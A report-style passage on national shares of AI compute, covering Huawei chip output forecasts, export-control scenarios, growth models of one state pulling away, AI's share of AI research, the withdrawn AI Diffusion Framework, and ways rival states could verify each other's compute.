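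## Forecasts and models of one state pulling away

A lead in AI compute would probably have to become much larger than any lead today to overcome such limits. Forecasts of national shares suggest how large a lead ordinary investment and trade could produce. Economic models describe a more drastic possibility, in which a lead grows because it is already large.

### How many chips Huawei can make

*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the estimated ranges.

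Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Its 2026 chips draw on four sources of memory:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, plus some smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The stockpile should run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. Epoch AI breaks the gap into two parts:

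*gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory*

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to 11 as Chinese factories catch up, but the ratio of compute per gigabyte rises to 9 because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so Nvidia still has about 100 times as much compute.

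The 1% figure excludes the slower memory used in half of Huawei's 2026 chips. China can make this memory itself, so Huawei's actual output in 2028 could be well above 1% without any foreign parts. Huawei's published plans don't include chips with this memory after 2026, but plans can change in a shortage. Smuggling could also raise output. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output in 2028 would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. An optimistic case for Chinese memory production gives 12–18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

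The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China. It forecasts that China's AI processors will stop depending on foreign supply in 2027 or 2028, and puts Huawei's revenue from them at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 14 times the figure nine quarters earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives $7.5 billion for 2025 and an expected $12 billion for 2026. If both are right, Huawei earned more than 60% of its 2025 AI chip revenue in the last quarter, and its 2026 revenue would be well below four times that quarter's. Even if China no longer needs foreign supply, it could still produce few AI chips.

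Huawei's output is also only part of the AI compute China acquires. If the world adds about 32 million H100e in 2026, Huawei will supply about 3% of it. If Huawei were China's only source and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the share of the world's AI compute located in China would fall from 10% to about 4% in two years. Imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers will slow the fall and may prevent it.

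### Shares in 2031

Europe 2031 projects the opposite trend, with China's share rising from 11% to 15% by 2031. But it measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips provide 40% as much compute per watt as everyone else's. If that ratio holds, China's share of actual compute would rise only from about 5% to just under 7%. If Nvidia's chips become more efficient faster than Huawei's, it may not rise at all.

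| | Share of gigawatts in 2031 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | What remains |
| China | About 15% | A forecast by another group, the AI Futures Project |
| Europe | Slightly above 5%, after a peak of 8% in 2028 | Known and announced data centres |
| All others | About 11% | Partly announced data centres |

The projection for Europe assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. Europe 2031 lists large projects in the rest of the world totaling about 24 gigawatts, but the projected share for those countries is 11% of a world total of 373 gigawatts, or 41 gigawatts. Over two-fifths of that share is therefore not accounted for by named projects. Errors in any of the other figures carry over into the American figure.

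The world total is also a forecast. Europe 2031 assumes that its growth slows from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only so many of its most advanced machines. It estimates that half of those machines' output could supply 390–430 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, so the projected total is feasible.

Slower growth would make national shares of AI compute much harder to change. When the total stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, a country's share of the stock moves 60% of the way towards its share of that year's additions. At 1.25-fold growth, it moves only 20% of the way. The country ahead when growth slows will therefore tend to stay ahead for longer, although replacing worn-out chips will matter more by then.

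### What exports could do to the lead

The American government can change China's share faster than Huawei can. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how many times as much new compute the United States would acquire in 2026 as China, under different export rules. Its calculation, in B300-equivalents, amounts to

*American lead = 75% of the American-designed chips not sold to China ÷ (Chinese-made chips + American-designed chips that reach China)*

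The other 25% goes to American partners. IFP assumed 6.89 million B300-equivalents of American-designed chips and 167,000 of Chinese ones. Sales to China reduce what others receive only if supply can't expand.

| Chips that reach China | Lead if supply can expand | Lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| 4% of American-designed output, all smuggled | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
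| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 45% of all American-designed output | 1.6 to 1 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

These are ratios of one year's additions, so the 31 to 1 ratio isn't comparable with the 7 to 1 ratio in cumulative deliveries. The 31 to 1 ratio also holds only if enforcement is perfect. Smuggling 4% of American-designed output would cut the lead by more than half, because China makes so few chips itself.

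A second study, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), considered the older H200. Without exports or smuggling, the American lead was 21 to 1 if American companies used 8-bit arithmetic and 49 to 1 if they made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which only the newer chips support. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the lead to between 4.0 and 1.3 to 1 in the 8-bit case (1.2 in the study's summary) and to between 6.7 and 2.1 to 1 in the 4-bit case. IFP opposed the sales, and its most extreme scenarios assume that Chinese companies would buy an enormous number of chips.

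They never got the chance, because Beijing restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. IFP reports a price of $40,000 to $55,000 for an H200, so $2.4 billion would buy about 44,000 to 60,000 chips, close to Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 on the mainland. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would cost at least $24 billion at those prices, so either Nvidia booked most of those sales in other quarters or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

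IFP had expected any Chinese ban to be brief or narrow, because China's own factories couldn't meet demand. Instead, the outcome for 2026 is closest to the row with smuggling alone. If Beijing released all 600,000 chips, the ratio in that row would fall from 11.7:1 to about 8.6:1. Forecasting the lead therefore depends partly on predicting the decisions of two governments, neither of which has been consistent.

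### A decisive strategic advantage

None of these forecasts implies that one state could rule the others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called that position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a stronger condition than hegemony, since a state that nobody can check may still be unable to govern the others. A state might also have this ability without using it.

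Bostrom was mainly concerned with how fast AI would improve once it approached human ability. If the crucial stage took decades, a project one year behind would be at little disadvantage, but if it took a few weeks, a project months behind would not have started it by the time the leader finished.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could grow to produce more than 99% of world output while remaining at peace with every other country. He leaves military intervention out of the analysis and calls the piece speculative.

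If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow 2% a year, the ratio stays at eight. The larger economy's relative lead widens only if it grows faster. Today extra output doesn't produce many extra workers, but an economy whose workers are AI systems and robots could spend its output on more of them, which would raise output further.

### When a lead grows by itself

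A small model shows what this requires. Let *C* be a country's effective compute, and suppose that each year it adds

*k × Cᵖ*

where *k* is a constant and *p* measures returns to scale. If *p* is 1, a country with twice as much compute adds twice as much. If *p* is below 1, it adds less than twice as much, perhaps because the best sites and easiest discoveries go first. If *p* is above 1, it adds more than twice as much, because better AI also speeds up the making of chips and software.

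Suppose country A starts with 7 units of compute and country B with 1, which is roughly the American lead by location, and *k* is set so that A's compute doubles in the first year.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead at the start | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| After 1 year | 3.8 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| After 2 years | 2.7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| After 3 years | 2.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 35 to 1 |

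The starting lead is the same in every column, so a compute share on its own can't show which column the world is in.

Davidson's illustration uses a curve equivalent to *p* = 2. On such a curve, output becomes infinite at a finite date, and the larger country reaches that point first. Real growth would run into limits on energy, materials and building speed long before then, so how far the larger country pulls ahead depends on how long *p* stays above 1.

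The available figures show little sign of increasing returns in hardware. If returns were above 1 and nothing else changed, growth in the world's chip supply would speed up as the stock grew, but growth in sales has slowed since 2023. The five American hyperscalers did increase their share of the stock, as a model with *p* above 1 predicts, but export controls and a rush of investment would produce the same result.

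If countries trade freely, they grow as a single bloc, so in Davidson's analysis a state that goes it alone needs more than 50% of world output at the start to pull away. The United States has about 25%. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The 70% figure follows if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.

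The outcome therefore depends on which resource produces more of itself. The United States already passes the 50% test if that resource is compute, since Epoch AI puts its share at 72%. It fails by a wide margin if growth also needs factories, mines and people in proportion. Davidson thinks AI would need a great deal of physical equipment, most of which is outside the United States. American AI systems might direct German workers to build robots in German factories, and the new robots would be in Germany.

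### How fast rivals copy

The objection that Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. In the model, suppose that at the end of each year B copies enough to close a fraction *c* of the gap. B then has at least *c* times as much as A, so

*A's lead after copying ≤ 1 ÷ c*

If B closes 10% of the gap every year, A's lead after copying cannot exceed 10 to 1, however large *p* is. This limit is less reassuring if A can grow fiftyfold between rounds of copying.

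Chips also can't be copied as software can. If B's software is always *L* years behind and software efficiency grows by a factor of *s* each year, then

*A's lead in effective compute = lead in chips × s^L*

With a 7 to 1 lead in chips, the result is:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | B is 2 months behind | B is 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 10-fold | 10 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
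| 100-fold | 15 to 1 | 103 to 1 |

A constant lag in months can become a very large gap in capability if progress speeds up. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* applies the same reasoning to poor countries, and compares the widening gap to cyclists spreading out as they start downhill. With a ten-year lag, the leader is 1.3 times as rich as the follower if incomes grow 3% a year, and almost 14 times as rich if they grow 30% a year. In the paper's central scenario, delayed adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would be without the delay.

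Copying may also become harder. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do the research, few people will know secrets worth stealing and human spies will have nowhere to work. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The reply assumes that AI systems will keep secrets better than people. If the burst of software progress soon runs out, followers could also catch up while the leader is still building factories.

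Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. The American government would have to block sales that American companies want to make and exclude democratic allies from trade. Davidson thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies, which already produces more than half of world output, is more likely to pull ahead and leave authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to outgrow the rest of the world.

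### AI that does AI research

If AI systems could do all the work of improving AI, compute would determine how fast AI improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which only compute limits progress. A country's share of compute would then be close to its share of the world's AI researchers, and returns above 1 would be much more plausible.

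Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes public measures of how much AI research AI itself performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its most specific level. Its model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

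A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but the effect on speed is smaller than it sounds. If the index measured working time, and the AI-led part took no time at all while the rest took as long as before,

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35*

AI also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had sped up its research significantly, though not yet doubled its speed. Claude produced the ratings and may have overrated its own contribution.

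Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some components with people still involved. But the next month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

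These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Writing code faster doesn't speed up a project that is waiting for experiments to run, and a company may need more automation just to keep its pace as discoveries get harder. Kavukcuoglu also used a looser standard than those used in safety assessments, and had a product to promote. On this evidence, AI is doing much more of the work than it did a year ago, but its effect on the pace of progress is modest or hard to detect.

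Even a modest speedup from AI would increase a lead. If AI made software research 1.5 times as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become about 5.2-fold. With B still seven months behind and a chip lead of 7 to 1, A would have 18 times B's effective compute instead of 13 times. But Chinese developers can also use AI for research, which may shorten their lag.

### What could hold a leader back

Other states can respond to a growing lead by forming a coalition. If every other state joined, the coalition would have 28% of the world's AI compute, and the leader would still have 2.6 times as much. But the coalition would include Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory makers and ASML, so it could stop the leader's stock of compute from growing, although doing so would greatly harm its own members. Coalitions are also hard to hold together, because the leader can offer individual states chips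 or protection to stay out.

Davidson considers a related problem within a winning bloc. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to start. A shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome the fear, and a single state wouldn't face the problem, because its government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

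Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to attacks on data centres.

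A threat of sabotage doesn't depend on the attacker's share of compute. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by seven months removes the lead. Destroying data centres at random would achieve far less, since even the largest American site has only about 3% of the country's compute. The attacker would have to find the right project, act before it succeeded and accept retaliation against its own data centres. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because a government knows when a missile has hit it. When another country's software improves gradually, there is no clear point at which to act, and a government might wait too long or attack a harmless project.

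Trade gives weaker states some nonviolent leverage. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* recounts that China cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets to the United States. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia's chip sales to China had to resume for those supplies to restart. A country with a small share of compute thus used another resource to get more. Davidson thinks a leader expecting very fast growth might accept even a temporary threefold fall in output to escape such dependence.

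Physical construction would slow any breakaway. Davidson considers a single company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would need to double its capital nine times, or once a month. Davidson estimated that each doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI, so the same growth would take nine years. He later came to think faster doubling more plausible. A state would start with far more capital than a company, and might eventually claim resources that nobody yet owns, above all solar energy in space, which could make a temporary lead permanent.

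### Which numbers could serve as a warning

The simplest warning sign would be one country's share passing 50%. The United States has exceeded that threshold in every count since March 2025 that gives its share by location or ownership, but it has not gained control over other states, so the threshold can't indicate when such control is near. A threshold of 10 to 1 over the runner-up gives different results depending on how compute is counted. The American lead is 13 to 1 by ownership, excluding smuggled chips, but 7 to 1 by location.

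A warning triggered by a growing lead would be more relevant, but measurement errors would cause false alarms. Estimates of the compute in Chinese hands at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, range from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20%. Suppose that errors of this size are independent from year to year and that the American figure is exact.

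| Alarm sounds if the measured lead rises in a year by | False alarms when the true lead is constant | Chance of catching a true rise of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% of years | 78% |
| 50% | 8% of years | 50% |
| 100% | Under 1% of years | 15% |

A sensitive alarm would go off falsely about once every four years, and a cautious one would miss most rises of 50%. Using the same method every year would help, because errors that repeat each year cancel out when years are compared. Even so, most alarms would be false if real breakaways are rare. If a breakaway began in one year out of 100 and always triggered an alarm of intermediate sensitivity, there would be about eight false alarms for each true one.

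False alarms about one state pulling away can do harm. The list of AI supercomputers showed China's share rising up to early 2022. That rise may not have been real, but a rival that favored sabotage might have acted on it.

Under the growth models, one state may be pulling away if three signs appear together: the leader's growth speeds up as its stock grows, followers stop closing the gap even though the leader's methods have been public for months, and the leading government cuts off the ways in which others learn. By late 2026, growth in chip sales had slowed, and open models had fallen only slightly further behind. The third sign was partly present, in the American rule on remote access and in companies' safeguards against distillation. Requiring all three signs would prevent many false alarms but delay the warning.

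### China and everyone else

The same tests apply to China. It has far less than half of the world's AI compute, and Huawei's outlook makes a rapid rise in its share unlikely this decade. After 2030, China might have its own advanced lithography machines, while the United States could run short of electricity. If the world's stock of compute still grew 2.5-fold a year and China took 60% of the additions, its share would rise from 10% to 52% in two years. If the stock grew only 1.25-fold a year, China would need more than seven years to pass 50% with the same share of additions. Davidson also thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if advanced AI required a massive industrial build-up. A Chinese lead that large would justify as much alarm as an American one, and as much doubt about whether it would bring control.

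For third countries, the ratio between the two leaders matters less than whether they have an alternative supplier. While both compete, a country refused American chips or models may be able to get Chinese ones, and vice versa. If either side pulled away, that choice would disappear, even for the winner's allies. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of compute, and describes an alternative future in which Europe has 15% of compute in 2031 instead of 5%. About nine of the ten extra percentage points would come from the American share.

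Countries without the money for that have fewer options. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that Washington would welcome a plan to undercut American companies' exclusive models with open ones after four months. He favoured tying particular national industries to American AI development in ways that benefit both sides. The interviewer, Tom Reed, pointed out that this is easier for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, which already make things the chip industry needs.

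## Rules that used compute shares, and how shares could be verified

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the American government issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that limited how much AI compute most countries could buy. It is the nearest equivalent in computing to the naval ratios of 1922, except that one government set the limits alone. The next administration withdrew the rule four months later, just before companies had to comply, so it is an example of how officials can write compute quantities into law, but it was never tested in practice.

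### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) explains that officials feared advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and run mass surveillance, but also expected large benefits from the same models in trusted hands. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that the rule also had the strategic aims of reducing the number of spare chips that could leak to China and keeping most countries at least a generation behind the best models.

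Lawyers and analysts called the rule's three groups of countries tiers.

| Tier | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates | A national cap, with separate allowances for approved companies |
| 3 | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Officials would refuse nearly all licences |

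### Converting the cap into chips

The rule measured compute in total processing performance (TPP), the official unit of American chip controls:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits*

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either figure gives a TPP of about 15,830, so TPP mostly avoids the ambiguity about number formats that makes China's official totals hard to interpret. If a chip's formats give different results, its TPP is the highest of them.

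BIS (2025) set the national cap at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

*790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s*

That agrees with Harithas's figure of 49,901 and with the 50,000 advanced chips in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

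Harithas also converts the cap into newer chips, as 21,987 B200s or 13,192 of the later B300s. This conversion counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s because the B300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, but it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. A country that bought B300s but used 16-bit arithmetic would have reached its cap with about 33,000 H100e of useful compute instead of 49,900.

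Harithas describes the cap as shrinking because the number of chips it allows falls with each generation. The amount of compute allowed would have stayed the same, but its share of the world total would have shrunk quickly. A stock of 50,000 H100e was about 0.7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and 0.25% a year later. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, that share will be 0.04% at the end of 2027.

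### What the national cap left out

Chips for companies with special approval did not count towards the cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

| Buyer | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All other unapproved buyers in a country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One company with approval for a particular country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

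Several approved companies could therefore each install more than six times the national cap in the same Tier 2 country, so the cap did not limit the share of AI compute located there.

Companies based in Tier 1 could apply for a broader approval that set limits as percentages instead of amounts. They could put no more than 25% of their own AI compute outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. An American company with 1 million H100e would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home, and could have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

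These limits were loose for the largest companies. The five American hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all five had held the approval, they would have had to keep 7.1 million in the United States. That is 36% of the world total and half of what the country actually hosts. Together they could have put almost 1 million in one Tier 2 country, 20 times its national cap.

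The 7% limit would have been much tighter for a host that wanted one very large site. To own all 2.5 million H100e planned for Stargate UAE, a single company would have needed about 36 million in total, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

### Objections and withdrawal

Harithas predicted that Tier 2 countries would resent the rule. It put Poland and the Baltic states, firm American allies, in the same group as Yemen. Malaysia had been on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates also had large plans. Supporters of the rule could reply that most AI compute was already in Tier 1 and that few other countries had a prospect of leading in AI. Harithas answered that forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it would never win.

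He expected some of these countries to build alternatives that depended less on the United States. He also thought the rule created an incentive to publish models openly, because it restricted exports of advanced models' weights but exempted weights that anyone could download. If so, the rule might have strengthened China's position as a supplier of open models.

Most Tier 2 countries had a weak case against the limit on quantity, because 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion by Harithas's estimate, far more than many of them would have spent. Countries with bigger plans could use the company allowances. Their stronger objection was to American control, since the allowances required American security standards, reports to Washington and an end to reliance on certain Chinese equipment.

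Morrison Foerster reports that American partners and allies protested, as did industry. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025) dates the withdrawal to 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The Bureau formally repealed the framework only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody ever enforced it, so Harithas's predictions were never properly tested.

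### American rules in December 2026

Current American rules contain no national caps, but one sets a ratio between two countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* explains that shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. If nobody else bought the chip, China could get up to a third of the supply (0.5 ÷ 1.5). The ratio covers these older chips but not the newer ones that American companies buy, so it does not fix China's share of all compute.

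The same policy could distort customs data. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and that officials still generally refuse to license shipments to China from third countries. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore travels to the United States before it goes to China. An analyst who counts chips by first destination would add it to the American total.

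The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 may eventually improve the data on use. Data centre operators now have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, information that outside estimates of rented compute lack. The Bureau will also require licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies are exempt there if the exporter files reports. But the remote-access requirement does not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, so a count based on its licences would miss some of the compute that Chinese companies rent.

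AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate that customers and suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. It adds that Chinese developers may move training to China and run finished models abroad. The compute they use abroad would then become a poorer guide to what they can train.

Congress may tighten the rules further. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of these bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would change China's share of compute little unless the US government would otherwise have allowed those sales.

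The Chip Security Act could matter more for measurement because, as introduced in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The act was part of the debate over the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How rivals could check each other's compute

A treaty on compute shares would need evidence that each side could check without trusting the other. Six methods might supply it.

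| Method | What it would reveal | Cost in secrecy | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Model, owner and site of every chip | High, since it exposes companies' plans and lists targets | No international registry |
| Location check | Rough position of a chip | Low | Optional software from Nvidia |
| Declared data centres | Where a state says its compute is | Moderate | The Diffusion Framework would have required reports by site |
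| Inspections | Whether a site holds the declared chips | High | Long use in nuclear arms control, none under an AI treaty |
| Satellite images and power records | Large sites and their rough electricity use | Low for images, higher for detailed meter readings | Researchers already use both |
| Chips that attest their own use | Summary facts about the work chips have done | Low, if the design is secure | Only some components exist |

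The Diffusion Framework came close to creating a registry for approved companies. Twice a year, the companies would have reported the number and type of advanced chips at each site, along with losses, failures and resales. The framework's public dashboard of national totals would have been less useful because it counted licensed compute, and licensed chips do not always arrive, as with sales to China in 2026.

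A treaty registry could start at the factory, since TSMC and a few packaging plants handle most of the world's advanced chips. Inspectors would then compare output with declarations:

*missing chips = chips made − chips installed − chips in storage − chips scrapped*

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Small errors in the chip accounts would still matter, because missing 2% of a world stock of 50 million H100e would leave 1 million H100e unaccounted for, almost as much as Colossus 2. The accounts would also depend on China opening its own chip factories to the same checks.

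**Location checks.** The Diffusion Framework asked companies seeking approval for a particular country to show how they would verify that chips had stayed there, and suggested timing replies to nearby secure servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is close:

*greatest possible distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2*

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without copying its secret key to a machine near the server.

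The check does not identify who owns or rents the chip, and it would get no response from a military data centre with no outside connection. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that can help operators track where their chips are. An operator who installs it voluntarily has little reason to cheat, so experience with it provides little evidence of how well location checks would work against a hostile government.

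**Declarations and inspections.** Inspectors could visit a random sample of declared sites. Suppose a state declares 100 data centres and gives false figures for five. Visits to ten sites would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the five, and visits to 25 a 77% chance. Visits to declared sites would not find a data centre that the state had left off its list, so the treaty would also need a right to inspect suspected undeclared sites.

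Inspectors could learn how a company arranges its chips, who its customers are and where its cooling is vulnerable. States have accepted comparable intrusions before. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections of each other's nuclear forces a year. But a verification system can fail even after years of routine use. The New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

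Satellite images are the best way to find undeclared sites, because a state can take them without its rival's permission. They work poorly for underground sites or chips scattered among ordinary data centres. Power records can then confirm how much electricity a site uses, but its compute remains uncertain because chips differ so much in efficiency.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. That processor would monitor all the data entering and leaving the AI chip. It could sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from other chips. A developer could then prove, for example, that training a model took less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or the method. If somebody tried to open the case, the device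 would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

The design would be public so that rival states could examine it. Existing chips have some of the necessary encryption, but Petrie and colleagues say that several technical problems remain and that early versions might be less secure. The chips now in use would lack the device. Ignoring retirements, they would make up 16% of the stock after two years if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, but 64% if growth slowed to 1.25-fold.

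Petrie and colleagues also suggest that each device could stop working unless its owner installed an approved update, perhaps every three months. If a single government controlled approval, it could shut down its rivals' compute by withholding an update. If every member state had to agree, any of them could shut down everyone's compute. Petrie and colleagues allow for approval by a quorum of states, which would avoid both problems only if no single state or bloc could block approval.

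### When a share becomes a target

Once rules depend on compute shares, governments and companies have a reason to change their measured share without changing what they can do. Whether they want it to look larger or smaller depends on the rule. Under a cap, for example, Gulf states that now advertise enormous campuses would gain from reporting less compute.

The Diffusion Framework offered several ways to avoid its limits:

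- **Small purchases.** Ten unrelated buyers, each importing 1,699 H100s a year for three years, would have brought in about 51,000 chips outside the national cap. The rule treated companies with the same parent as one buyer, but officials would have had to trace the ownership.
- **Chips below the threshold.** The cap counted only chips above a set performance level. Nvidia's H20 fell below it, so a country could have bought any number of them without using up its allocation, even though the H20 is good at running models.
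- **Changes of ownership.** The percentages applied to compute that a company owned. It could have sold a foreign data centre and rented it back, although the new owner would have needed its own authorisation.
- **Growth at home.** A company above the 7% limit could comply by buying more chips for its American sites instead of removing any from abroad.

Limits on location also encourage companies to move chips to other countries or rent them there. A treaty that counted only chips in China would miss the third of Chinese companies' compute that Pilz and Khan expect to be abroad. The remote-access rule closes part of this gap but gives operators a reason to split Chinese customers' compute among unconnected sites, each below the licensing threshold.

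A treaty could reduce these incentives by limiting host, owner and user shares together. It would need more intrusive checks, because satellite images can reveal a data center but not who is renting it.

### Limits on compute and limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting what AI can do rather than the chips it uses. Leading developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity.

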